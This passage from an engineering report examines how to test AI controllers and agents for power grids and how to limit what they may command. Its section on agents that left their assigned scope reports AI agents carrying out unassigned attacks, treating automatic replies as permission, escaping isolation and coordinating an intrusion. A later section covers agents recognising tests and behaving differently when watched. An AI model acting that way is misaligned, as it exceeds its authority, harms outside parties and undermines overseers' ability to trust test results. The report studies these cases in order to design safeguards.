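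Nobody knows how quickly the probability of a blackout falls as its size approaches a whole North American interconnection, because no blackout has taken down an entire one. A cascade may also stop at a boundary inside a larger grid. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal had a total blackout, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* records no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe beyond a small area of France.

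The cost of a blackout may grow faster than its size in megawatts. Carreras and colleagues assume that larger blackouts last longer, so that cost is proportional to the megawatts lost raised to the power 1.5. On the Western grid, blackouts above 1,000 megawatts then carry about 12 times the total risk of those between 100 and 1,000. If cost is instead proportional to size, they carry less than three times as much. Adding one hypothetical blackout of the whole grid to the record raises these ratios to 55 and about five. Hines and colleagues found no significant link between size and duration, which favours the lower ratio in each case, although they later reported an error in the graph of that result.

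All these records come from grids that were not under the control of a single AI system. For a new controller, the designer can at least add up the demand it could disconnect directly. If its switches serve 400 megawatts of demand, it could cause a larger loss only through a cascade.

### Cascades as a branching process

A branching model treats a cascade like a family tree. Each failure causes some number of further failures, and each of those may cause more. If a failure causes λ others on average, one initial failure leads to λ failures in the next round, λ² in the round after that, and so on. When λ is below 1, the average total is

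1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for independent chance events, the chance of a large cascade is as follows.

| Average further failures per failure, λ | Average total | Chance of 100 or more failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Less than 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% |

If λ, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the average cascade only doubles in size, but a cascade of 100 or more failures becomes about 12 times as likely. A controller that saves money by running the network with less spare capacity can raise λ in this way. Staff who judge the controller by everyday outages might notice little change.

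The model can be used to estimate how often a controller will cause a failure of a given size. Suppose a controller causes an initial failure once in 10,000 hours on a grid where λ is 0.9. It will start a cascade of 100 or more failures about once in 67 years. An operator running 500 independent copies of the controller should expect such a cascade about every seven weeks.

According to Carreras and colleagues, a large utility can estimate λ, the average number of further failures, from one year of line outages instead of waiting decades for big blackouts, because λ does not have a heavy tail. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007) attributes the power law in blackout sizes to this kind of cascading.

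Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, reject the branching-process explanation. A branching process with λ equal to 1 produces a power law with exponent 0.5, a much heavier tail than the records show. It also ignores the physics of power flow, in which losing one line can overload another far away. They propose that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes do. When line failures split a grid into islands, an island with a big city and too little generation has to cut off many people at once. American city sizes follow a power law with exponent 1.37, close to the 1.3 that an earlier analysis found for the number of customers cut off in blackouts.

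They tested the idea on a model of the German grid. Even when they loaded its lines heavily, 90% of blackouts involved a single separation of the network and fewer than 4% involved four or more, so most blackouts did not resemble a long chain of small losses. But the simulated cascades spread only through overloaded lines, whereas the Iberian cascade spread through rising voltage and plants that disconnected one after another.

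The disagreement affects how worried an operator should be about lost spare capacity. In the branching model, heavier loading can change the shape of the tail. In the city model, city sizes determine the tail's exponent, and loading only modestly changes how often large blackouts occur. Nesti and colleagues therefore doubt that network upgrades are the best defence, and suggest local generation and storage to help customers get through a blackout. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet fully explained where the power laws come from. Until someone does, it seems prudent to assume that a controller that uses up spare capacity could make the tail heavier.

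### When power and communications fail together

A blackout also disables communications networks once the backup batteries and generators at base stations and exchanges run out. Grid operators need those networks to see measurements, send commands and talk to power plants. In 2010 the physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published an influential model of this mutual dependence in *Nature*, using the 2003 Italian blackout as their example.

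Their model has two networks, and each node in one depends on a partner in the other. A node fails if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the largest surviving part of its own network. Each failure can therefore cause others on the opposite side, which come back and cause more. For two random networks in which nodes have k links on average, the share S of nodes that still work at the end satisfies

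S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

where p is the share that survived the initial damage. A single network follows the same equation without the square.

If k is 4, a single network shrinks gradually and keeps a large connected part until damage has removed 75% of its nodes. The linked pair collapses when the initial damage passes about 39%. At that point the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31% to almost none, so an operator watching the pair degrade would get very little warning.

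The model's assumptions are severe. A real substation does not shut down the moment it loses its data link, because its relays keep working locally. A base station has a backup battery, and part of a grid can keep running after it separates from the rest if it has enough generation. The model also tracks connections but not the flow of electricity. In 2017 Mert Korkali, Paul Hines and colleagues compared it with more detailed simulations of power and communications. In all but their most extreme cases, closer coupling made the system less vulnerable, because communications let operators and controllers intervene during a cascade.

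The direction of the effect therefore depends on whether the links survive long enough to be useful. In the Iberian blackout, the grid collapsed within seconds, too quickly for batteries at base stations to run down. The communications networks' dependence on grid power mattered afterwards, when failed voice links hampered restoration and telephone and internet service failed in many places. However, a fall in internet traffic overstates the damage to the network, because customers' routers lose power too.

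An AI agent that runs in a distant data centre and sends commands over a public network depends on both to work. The operator should work out what the agent needs to keep running through the longest blackout it is meant to help with.

### Forecasts of AI-related failures

No AI controller has caused a large blackout, so forecasters can't rely on past cases. One alternative is to choose a level of damage and work out what would produce it. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, starts from an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. It estimates that such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, at a cost of about $140 per person per day. That would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a power grid.

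GovAI considers two routes, destroying critical equipment and starting a cascade that the attackers then keep going. It finds no single technical obstacle to either, but coordinating attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets is hard. Leading states may already be able to do this, but fear of retaliation restrains them outside a war. GovAI concludes that the scenario is a poor trigger for expensive precautions, and that attacks causing $10 billion in losses would be a more useful threshold.

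The estimate concerns deliberate attackers and gives no probability, so it cannot be used to forecast accidents. Its main lesson for accidents is that duration matters. A controller's error might start a cascading outage, but keeping power off for a week requires damaged equipment or continued interference.

The damage figure depends heavily on economic assumptions. Fortune (2015) reported a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge in which hackers disable 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and cause a blackout of about four days. The blackout costs $243 billion, more than twice GovAI's figure for a shorter one. Doubling the number of generators raises the cost to $1 trillion. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a much smaller sabotage scenario, in which about a million customers lose power.

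Another method starts from the cost of a past disaster. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes an AI that keeps restricting access to the systems it manages and resists removal. It estimates the cost of this scenario as what Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria would have cost if it had struck the whole United States. Maria did an estimated $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, or 87% of the island's annual economic output. The comparison accounts for months without electricity, but it also includes the destruction of houses and power lines, which such an AI would mostly leave intact.

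Metaculus pools forecasts from many people. In response to a question by dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), its forecasters gave a 1% chance of an AI-caused infrastructure disaster before 2025, and none occurred. This single result is almost no evidence of their accuracy, because a forecast of 5% would have looked just as good. The forecast on a related question, whether a cyberattack against AI systems will cause a significant American blackout before 2028, stood at 11%.

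In February, the consultancy Gartner (2026) made the boldest claim. It expects a badly configured AI system to bring down essential national infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. This is the only one of these forecasts about an ordinary mistake by a well-meaning engineer, and Gartner's example of a model that misclassifies demand as instability and disconnects whole regions is realistic enough. But the announcement contains no data, method or probability, and Gartner refers its clients to a separate report. The announcement also doesn't define how much has to stop working, or for how long, for the prediction to count as correct. An operator can add the example to a hazard analysis but has no reason to use the date in a risk calculation.

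## Testing for unforeseen behaviour before the handover

An operator can discover some unforeseen failures before the handover by running the controller where its mistakes do no damage. Engineers commonly start with a simulation, move to a digital twin, then connect the controller to real equipment in a laboratory, and finally run it alongside the live network without letting it send commands.

### Four stages of testing

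In a simulation, the designer can test how the automated system responds to losing the grid's largest power plant a thousand times overnight, in any weather and at any level of demand. Simulation is the best stage of testing for finding bad decisions, such as disconnecting customers to reduce losses, but it can't reveal a failure that depends on something missing from the model. In Spain, for example, some plants disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and a model that assumes every relay follows the rules would not reproduce that.

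A digital twin is a computer model of a particular network that is automatically kept up to date with the network's measurements. The designer can use it to test the controller on the flows recorded last Tuesday, with the same lines out for repair. This can expose failures specific to that network, but the twin will lack any information missing from the operator's records and sensor data. Spanish operators mostly could not monitor solar units below one megawatt, so a twin of their grid would have had to rely on estimates of rooftop solar output.

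The third stage uses real equipment. In *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*, Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, describes testing an AI controller that coordinates inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. After trying the controller in simulation, the team connected commercial inverters and batteries to a simulated grid that responded in real time, a method called power hardware-in-the-loop. One of the engineers says that simulations don't really capture communication problems. In the laboratory, the team could check whether the controller still performed well when messages arrived late.

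Late messages can make a good controller dangerous. Suppose the voltage is 10 kilovolts too high, and at each step the controller corrects 1.2 times the error it measures. With fresh measurements, the error goes from 10 to −2 to 0.4 and soon disappears. If each measurement arrives one step late, the error in kilovolts instead goes

10, 10, −2, −14, −12, 5, 19, 13, −10, −26

and the swings keep growing. A simulation that ignored delays would show only the first result. A laboratory has room for only a few devices, however, so an interaction among hundreds of power plants still has to take place inside the simulated part.

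In the last stage, often called shadow running, the controller receives live measurements, but its commands go to a log instead of to the network. It is exposed to faulty sensors, missing data and situations that nobody thought to simulate. Staff can compare its choices with their own, but they can't see how the network would respond. In the example above, the log would show a reasonable-looking recommendation to reduce the voltage by 12 kilovolts, but the growing swings would never happen. Shadow running is also slow, since a year of it includes only one winter.

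Some failures can therefore appear only after the controller has some authority. Sandia's team then let its controller act at two small sites in Texas. In one comparison, the team ran it for one full day and left it off for another. The voltage there typically runs about 5% high, and the controller brought it closer to the target. Differences in weather or demand between the two days may explain part of the improvement, and the test was far too short to reveal a rare failure.

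### Simulating rare events

Random simulation finds rare failures very slowly. If a failure has probability p in each run, an estimate from n runs has a relative error of about

1 / √(np)

A tester needs about 100 million runs to estimate a one-in-a-million chance with a relative error of 10%. Albustami and Taha needed 15 seconds for a detailed simulation, and at that speed one computer would take 48 years to finish the runs.

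Importance sampling cuts this number by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation than they are in reality, then correcting for it:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

Here p̂ is the estimated chance of failure and xᵢ is the situation in run i. The real probability of that situation is f(xᵢ), and the tester generated it with probability g(xᵢ). I(xᵢ) is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. A failure that the tester made 100 times as likely counts for a hundredth as much.

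Suppose a region loses control of its voltage when all six of its power plants fail to respond, and each plant independently fails 10% of the time. The chance of losing control is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The tester instead simulates plants that fail half the time, so all six fail in one run out of 64. To correct for the higher failure rate, the tester gives each of these runs a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁶, or 0.000064, and dividing that by 64 gives one in a million again. The tester needs only about 6,300 runs for the same accuracy, which take 26 hours of computing.

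This works because someone already knew that the plants mattered. Suppose the controller also has a clock fault that does harm only while all six plants are responding. All six respond 53% of the time in reality but in only 1.6% of the simulated runs, so the tester is 34 times less likely to meet the fault in any given run than with ordinary random sampling. If the fault is rare, 6,300 runs will probably miss it, and the tester's estimate will look precise but be too low.

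Another method, splitting, suits runs that develop over time. The tester chooses several levels on the way to failure, such as 420, 425 and 430 kilovolts. Whenever a run reaches the next level, the tester copies it and lets each copy continue with different random events. The chance of failure is the product of the chances of reaching each level from the one before. With six levels and a 10% chance of passing each, the chance of failure is one in a million, and in the ideal case about 32,000 partial runs estimate it with a relative error of 10%. Eshra and colleagues used the same principle when they repeatedly kept the worst inputs to a language model.

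The tester has to know which measurements signal approaching failure. Spain's automatic emergency schemes were designed to respond to falling frequency. A tester who used the same measure of danger would have copied simulation runs in which the frequency fell and dropped those in which the voltage was rising. It therefore makes sense to reserve some computing time for ordinary random runs, which are inefficient but don't require the tester to guess how the system will fail.

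### Learned controllers on simulated grids

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. Researchers have tested many such controllers in Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission grid operator RTE. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists test grids with 5 to 118 substations. The controller can change how lines and other equipment connect within a substation to move power away from overloaded lines. It fails if it can't meet demand or part of the grid becomes disconnected.

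Grid2Op was the main basis for the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, including one at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2020. Entrants commonly combined learning with fixed rules. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL2Grid* that the results are hard to compare because each competition used different data and the teams chose their own inputs and short lists of actions.

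*Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) compared learned and rule-based controllers with one that did nothing, on 24 scenarios repeated with 30 random seeds. In all but a handful of the scenarios, no controller kept the grid running to the end. The comparison with doing nothing is important because a grid can often run for a while without help, and a controller deserves no credit for that time.

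RL2Grid, which Marchesini and colleagues designed with grid operators, is a standard version of the task. Each run covers a month in five-minute steps, and the survival rate is the share of the month that passes before the grid collapses. The table shows results for PPO, a common learning method, on the easiest setting, which offers 50 actions. The researchers tested PPO alone and with two rules based on operators' practice. The idle rule makes the controller do nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. The recovery rule makes it use those calm periods to return the grid to its original layout.

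| Simulated grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, planned maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random line failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random line failures and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

On the smallest grid, the idle rule also raised the survival rate of DQN, another learning method, from 0.07 to 0.86. Controllers there apparently failed largely because they acted when no action was needed. On the larger grids, no method, with or without these rules, survived more than 29% of the month on average, or about eight days.

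Even a survival rate of 0.99 is far below what a national grid requires. If collapses happen halfway through the month on average, that rate means a collapse in one month out of 50, or about one every four years.

Marchesini and colleagues also trained controllers with explicit penalties for overloading lines or splitting the grid. These controllers struggled even on the smallest grid and overloaded lines more severely than the others. The researchers suspect that the penalties made the task too hard to learn. Designers therefore can't assume that penalising violations during training will make a controller respect a limit.

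The results come from standard algorithms with at most 48 hours of computing, so better methods and more training might improve them a lot. But the tests leave out some dangers. The data are synthetic, and testing with random line failures doesn't show whether the grid always meets the N-1 rule. The simulator also moves in five-minute steps, so a collapse like the Iberian grid's, which came 27 seconds after the first large disconnection, would fit inside a single step.

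### AI agents on grid tasks

An AI agent needs a different kind of test, because it chooses which tools to use and then writes a report that someone may act on. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) presents GridDebugAgent, which diagnoses a problem on a simulated network, applies a fix, recalculates the power flows and tries again if the problem remains. In one example, the loss of a line leaves the voltage too high at two points. The agent lowers the generators' settings, and a new calculation shows that both voltages are back within limits.

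The test has 13 preset scenarios for each network. One is a healthy grid, which is useful because RL2Grid's controllers did a lot of harm by acting unnecessarily. The agent can also cut customers' supply, so a tester should check whether it solved any problems that way.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find dangerous combinations of failures. Its model grid has 46 lines and transformers, so 1,035 different pairs could fail. The agent can check at most 80 pairs by exact calculation, then must name up to 20 of the worst. A hidden program checks all 1,035 and scores the answer. An agent that picked its 80 pairs at random would find about four of the 52 that the test classes as dangerous.

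The researchers ran GPT-5.5 and three smaller language models alongside simple scripts, such as one that checks pairs of heavily loaded lines first. The agents differed in how many dangerous pairs they found. They also differed in whether they wasted calculations on duplicates, submitted an answer at all, and backed it with results. An operator who looked only at the final answer would miss these other differences.

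The main danger is a false-safe conclusion, in which an agent treats an unsafe grid as secure without a supporting calculation. Mylonas and colleagues measure this by the share of dangerous pairs missing from the agent's checked answers. There are 52 such pairs and the agent can name only 20, so even a perfect agent would be scored as missing 62%. The measure is useful for comparing agents, but it greatly exaggerates how often a good one would miss a danger. The test also leaves out voltage, so an agent with the best possible score could still overlook the kind of voltage failure that brought down the Iberian grid.

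*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) covers 41 families of engineering task and reports that cheaper and locally run models still make substantial errors. It recommends treating a task that every agent fails as a sign that the task or its scoring is defective. Such a failure is a good reason to inspect the test, but it may also occur because the agents share a weakness.

etn.se's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* reports that AI agents at RISE, a Swedish research institute, monitored a simulated kiln for drying timber. A humidity sensor slowly began to give wrong readings, and none of the agents identified the fault. According to the article, the bad readings led to damaged timber in the simulation, and no alarm went off. A slowly drifting voltage sensor would be a similar problem on a grid. If every available agent would miss it, an operator would want to know before handing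 over control.

### Idaho National Laboratory's TAIGR programme

There are no standard tests for a system to pass before a handover. Al-Refai and colleagues found that both power systems and communications networks lack standardised ways to evaluate the trustworthiness of AI agents. Idaho National Laboratory, another American government laboratory, is trying to develop standardised evaluations for grids through a voluntary programme called Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR). It is modelled on a federal programme that looks for security weaknesses in industrial control systems.

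*TAIGR*, an August 2025 article from Idaho National Laboratory, describes an initial workshop with utilities, suppliers and regulators, where many suppliers admitted that the industry had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of the AI products they were eager to sell. The laboratory then started the AMARANTH project with funding from the US Department of Energy. The laboratory plans to test AI tools for wrong but believable recommendations and for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

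The laboratory has a full-scale test grid that can carry up to 138 kilovolts. An AI controller could operate real high-voltage equipment there without putting the public at risk, which neither a simulation nor shadow running allows. But the article contains no test results, and the laboratory does not appear to have published any since. PNNL (2026), a third government laboratory, has announced a project with Amazon to evaluate AI tools that help grid operators in emergencies. That project is also too new to inform a handover.

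### AI agents that left their assigned scope

Some of the clearest recent examples of unexpected behaviour come from cybersecurity tests of general-purpose AI agents. An operator might build a grid agent on the same models, although these tests did not involve control of a grid.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested three OpenAI models in a full simulation with the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state explicitly what was in scope.

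Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An operator who plans to rely on an approval rule should test what the agent does when it gets a vague answer or no answer.

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI security test escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards. Testing agents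 one at a time can miss such behaviour, so an operator who intends to install ten agents should test all ten together.

AISI later had its own incident, in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Some experts mainly blame the tests. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who says that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that their isolation was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI risk council, considers the Hugging Face attack an example of negligence. Other cases support this view. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations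 after a configuration mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that even AISI made a setup error in a later test, which gave the models more initial access to a simulated network than the researchers had intended, although the internet was off.

Others see the agents themselves as unsafe. Poor isolation explains how they reached outside systems, but not why they attacked targets nobody had assigned them. In AISI's simulation, Astra sometimes did this despite explicit instructions. AISI concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents that the model might try the same outside a simulation.

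Misra's explanation resembles Samuel's reply to Wiener. The behaviour may have come entirely from training and still surprised the people who ran the test. An operator doesn't have to settle the dispute, because under both readings the operator needs a test environment with no route to live equipment. Under the second, the operator also needs limits that don't depend on the agent following instructions.

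### When an agent recognises a test

An agent may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the organisation's recent research activity.

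OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases in which a model reasons about how someone will grade it. The card also warns that seeing no failures in one setting does not show that a model is reliable in others.

Suppose an agent completes 30,000 test runs without a failure but recognises 90% of them as tests and behaves well in those because it recognises them. Only the other 3,000 runs are evidence about its behaviour in service, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The tester usually doesn't know what share the agent recognised, so can't make this correction. If the agent recognised every run, the tests would provide no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real.

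An agent that recognises a test may also behave worse than it would on a live network, taking more risks because it believes nothing around it is real. AISI names this awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results, and the true rate could be higher or lower than 29.2%. A failure in a test still shows that the agent is capable of the behaviour, but a clean result can't rule it out.

This problem mostly concerns AI agents. A relay cannot recognise a test, and neither can a small neural network that receives only voltages and breaker positions. The network may still have learned to exploit a quirk of its simulator.

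To make a test harder for an agent to recognise, the tester can use recorded measurements with their original errors and gaps, and reproduce the login screens and timing of the real control room. Shadow running gives fewer clues because the measurements are live, but an agent may notice that its commands never change anything. The tester can also search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Finding none is only weak evidence that the agent didn't recognise the test, since it can do so without writing that down.

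## Setting limits on what the system may command

Tests can't reveal every harmful behaviour, so the designer also has to limit the possible damage by restricting which commands the controller may send and how much each command may change. These restrictions apply whatever the reason for a command, so they also protect against failures nobody foresaw.

### The worst permitted sequence

It is safer to limit a controller's authority based on the worst sequence of commands it could be permitted to send than on the commands it will probably send, because the designer may not have foreseen every command. The designer assumes that the controller may send anything it is allowed to send, in the most harmful order and at the worst moment, and checks whether the network would survive until someone or something else could stop it. The sequence includes times when the controller sends nothing, because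 it can also do harm by failing to act when the network depends on it.

Grid operators already treat power plants this way. Under the N-1 rule, they keep enough reserve to survive the loss of the largest plant, regardless of how likely it is to trip.

In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. They would judge a decision rule by how it performs when an imagined adversary picks the most damaging conditions, rather than by its average performance. They also argue that a system needs tighter constraints as it gains autonomy. Their paper is a conceptual framework, so it supports the reasoning behind the rule but doesn't show how well the rule works on a live grid.

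The rule counts only the harm a controller could do before someone can intervene, so it allows more authority to a controller that acts slowly and visibly. One objection is that the rule is too harsh, because a control-room engineer could also black out a region, and nobody limits an engineer's authority by the worst thing they could do. The reason for treating a program differently is that engineers usually work one switch at a time, among colleagues who can object, while a program can send hundreds of commands before anyone looks at the screen.

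A tight limit on what the controller may change also makes its remaining authority much easier to analyse. Even forty switches have far too many combinations to simulate, so the worst sequence can be hard to find. If the controller may change at most two of the forty before a person reviews the result, there are only 820 possible changes, ignoring the order. At 15 seconds per detailed simulation, one computer could check them all in about three and a half hours.

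### A fleet of batteries

Suppose one controller manages batteries that can together absorb or supply 6,000 megawatts. If it switches them from full discharging to full charging, the effect on the grid is like losing 12,000 megawatts of generation, and the operator holds reserves for a loss of only 3,000. In trials the controller never changed the batteries' total output by more than a few hundred megawatts at once, so the designer caps the change from each command at 500.

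A cap of 500 megawatts per command does not stop a series of commands from exceeding the reserve. Six commands in the same direction use up the 3,000 megawatts of reserve, and the seventh brings the change to 3,500. At one command per second, this takes seven seconds. After 24 commands, the controller has made the full 12,000-megawatt swing without exceeding the cap.

The cap therefore has to apply to the total. The designer could let the controller move the fleet at most 1,000 megawatts away from an approved schedule. This would do little harm to ordinary trading, because staff can approve a full swing over an evening as part of the schedule.

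The designer still has to decide when the controller gets a new allowance. If it gets one every 15 minutes, it can use 1,000 megawatts just before one period ends and another 1,000 just after the next begins. Making it wait a full 15 minutes between moves prevents this, but it could still move the fleet by 4,000 megawatts in 45 minutes. It is safer to renew the allowance only after staff have approved a new schedule and confirmed that the reserves are available again.

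A cap on the net change also allows the controller to raise and lower the batteries' output by 500 megawatts every few seconds. The Iberian grid had a natural oscillation with a period of about five seconds, and a battery fleet whose output rose and fell in time with such an oscillation could make it grow. To prevent this, the designer also needs to cap the total change, counting both increases and decreases.

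If twenty copies of the program each manage 300 megawatts of batteries, the 1,000 megawatts has to be divided among all twenty, which leaves 50 megawatts each. A cap of 300 megawatts for each copy would allow the whole fleet to change by 6,000 megawatts.

Even a cap of 1,000 megawatts may be too high. The operator holds 3,000 megawatts of reserve to cover the loss of the largest plant, and a controller may well make its worst mistake just after a plant trips, when conditions are unusual. To cover both at once, the operator needs 4,000 megawatts of reserve or a lower cap.

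### Kinds of limit

The battery fleet needs several limits, because each leaves a gap when used alone.

| What the designer limits | Example for the batteries | What can still go wrong if this is the only limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which commands | Charge and discharge only, with no access to breakers or relay settings | The controller swings all 12,000 megawatts |
| Size of each command | 500 megawatts | Seven commands exceed the reserve |
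| Speed | 500 megawatts per minute | The change passes 3,000 megawatts after six minutes |
| Total change | 1,000 megawatts from the approved schedule | The whole change falls on one city |
| Area | 100 megawatts in any one district | Small changes in many districts add up |
| Duration | Each command expires after 15 minutes | The controller keeps renewing it |
| Irreversible actions | Staff must approve any command that could damage a battery | Harmless-looking commands cause a blackout |

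A speed limit is useful when it gives people or other equipment time to respond. If the batteries are limited to 500 megawatts per minute, control-room staff have six minutes to notice a problem, which is enough only if an alarm sounds early and someone knows how to stop the batteries. Amazon adopted a speed limit after a cloud outage in October 2025.

The limit for each area protects local equipment that a national limit does not. Suppose a city has four lines rated at 400 megawatts each, which together already carry 1,200 megawatts. If the controller charges batteries there that draw another 200 megawatts, losing one line would leave the other three carrying about 467 megawatts each, above their rating, and the national reserve couldn't relieve them.

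When a command expires, the batteries return to their schedule even if the controller has crashed or lost its connection. However, if commands covering 1,000 megawatts expire in the same second, the return itself causes a sudden change of 1,000 megawatts. The designer can avoid this by making the batteries return gradually.

Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks, because reversing a command doesn't always reverse its effects. An operator can close a breaker again in a second, but a city that lost power when the breaker opened may not get it back for hours.

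Dai and colleagues also account for how strongly one action affects later ones. A battery that the controller empties at noon can't support the grid in the evening, so the designer may need to reserve some stored energy as well as limit power.

These limits should hold even if the controller issues a command that would exceed them. Dai and colleagues point out that instructions in a prompt are not enforceable constraints. The operator can instead enforce the limits with access rights, settings in the battery equipment, or a guard, which is a separate, simpler component that checks each command.

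### Boeing's MCAS

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a small correction by the flight software became dangerous through repetition. A function called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. False readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed.

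The FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, explains that each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. When the pilots corrected the movement with a switch and then released it, MCAS reset and, five seconds later, pushed the nose down again. Each correction therefore allowed another command, and the total movement became more than the pilots could counter with the elevators, the surfaces that normally raise and lower the nose.

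Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had assessed a much milder malfunction than the software permitted. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that Boeing's engineers considered a single activation lasting three seconds, which moved the stabiliser by up to 0.81 degrees. The investigators' findings, which AirInsight reproduces, give the maximum as 2.5 degrees. At the same speed, MCAS would reach that in about nine seconds. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Boeing expected pilots to deal with a malfunction within three seconds. So Boeing assessed only the sequence it thought likely, in which pilots corrected the problem promptly.

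Repeated MCAS activation, reliance on one sensor and the crews' difficulty in recognising what was happening all contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Boeing's redesigned system compares two sensors and activates only once each time they detect a high angle of attack. It also has to stop while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. A network designer can likewise base a limit on what people need to recover.

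### The Southwest blackout of September 2011

Power grids have long used remedial action schemes, which automatically take drastic action in an emergency, and one of these schemes blacked out San Diego. Unlike an ordinary relay, which disconnects equipment that has a fault, a remedial action scheme disconnects or adjusts working equipment to protect the wider grid, for example by shutting down a power plant when a line overloads.

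On 8 September 2011, a 500-kilovolt line from Arizona towards San Diego tripped. FERC, the American energy regulator, and NERC, which writes North American grid standards, investigated what followed (FERC and NERC, 2012). The line had tripped several times before, most recently that July, without causing cascading outages. This time the day was hot, demand was near its peak, and power plants in San Diego and neighbouring Baja California were producing about 1,600 megawatts less than they could. Power shifted to other routes and overloaded them. Within 11 minutes, San Diego was relying on five lines that came from the north beside the San Onofre nuclear plant.

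Southern California Edison, the utility to the north, had installed a scheme that would disconnect all five lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps, or about 3,100 megawatts. Staff at the California ISO saw that the flow was above its normal limit of 2,500 megawatts and believed they had 30 minutes to reduce it. They had no alarm for the scheme's threshold. San Diego's utility could have disconnected about 240 megawatts of demand in two and a half minutes, but nobody told it that it needed to.

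A smaller scheme brought the system closer to the threshold. When a line east of San Diego overloaded, this scheme shut down more than 400 megawatts of generation in Mexico that San Diego was using, so still more power had to come from the north. Utilities had installed it for two problems that later grid changes had largely solved. Nobody had reviewed whether it was still necessary.

The separation scheme at San Onofre then operated for the first time. It left San Diego, Baja California and part of Arizona connected to each other but cut off from the rest of the western grid, with far too little generation. Automatic equipment disconnected customers to restore the balance, but several generators tripped at the same time and cancelled much of the benefit. The whole area lost power within 17 seconds. Two nuclear reactors on the other side of the separation also shut down, because their turbines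 accelerated when the lines opened. About 2.7 million customers lost power. Restoring all of San Diego's demand took 12 hours, and restoring the lost generation to the north took 87 hours.

Edison had not studied these effects. It had classified the scheme as a "safety net" and believed such schemes didn't need study. In the investigators' simulation, San Diego and Baja California kept their power if the scheme did nothing, with only minor overloads near San Onofre.

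They also simulated the scheme operating by mistake when nothing else was wrong. San Diego's voltage was likely to collapse if demand was above 3,500 megawatts. Demand was that high for 851 hours in 2010, about a tenth of the year, and a false signal during any of those hours could have blacked out the city.

This scheme was predictable because it had only one command and its owner knew exactly when it would send it. But the worst sequence it was permitted, sending that command on a busy afternoon, was enough to cause a blackout because nobody had checked how the grid would respond.

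### What the North American standard requires

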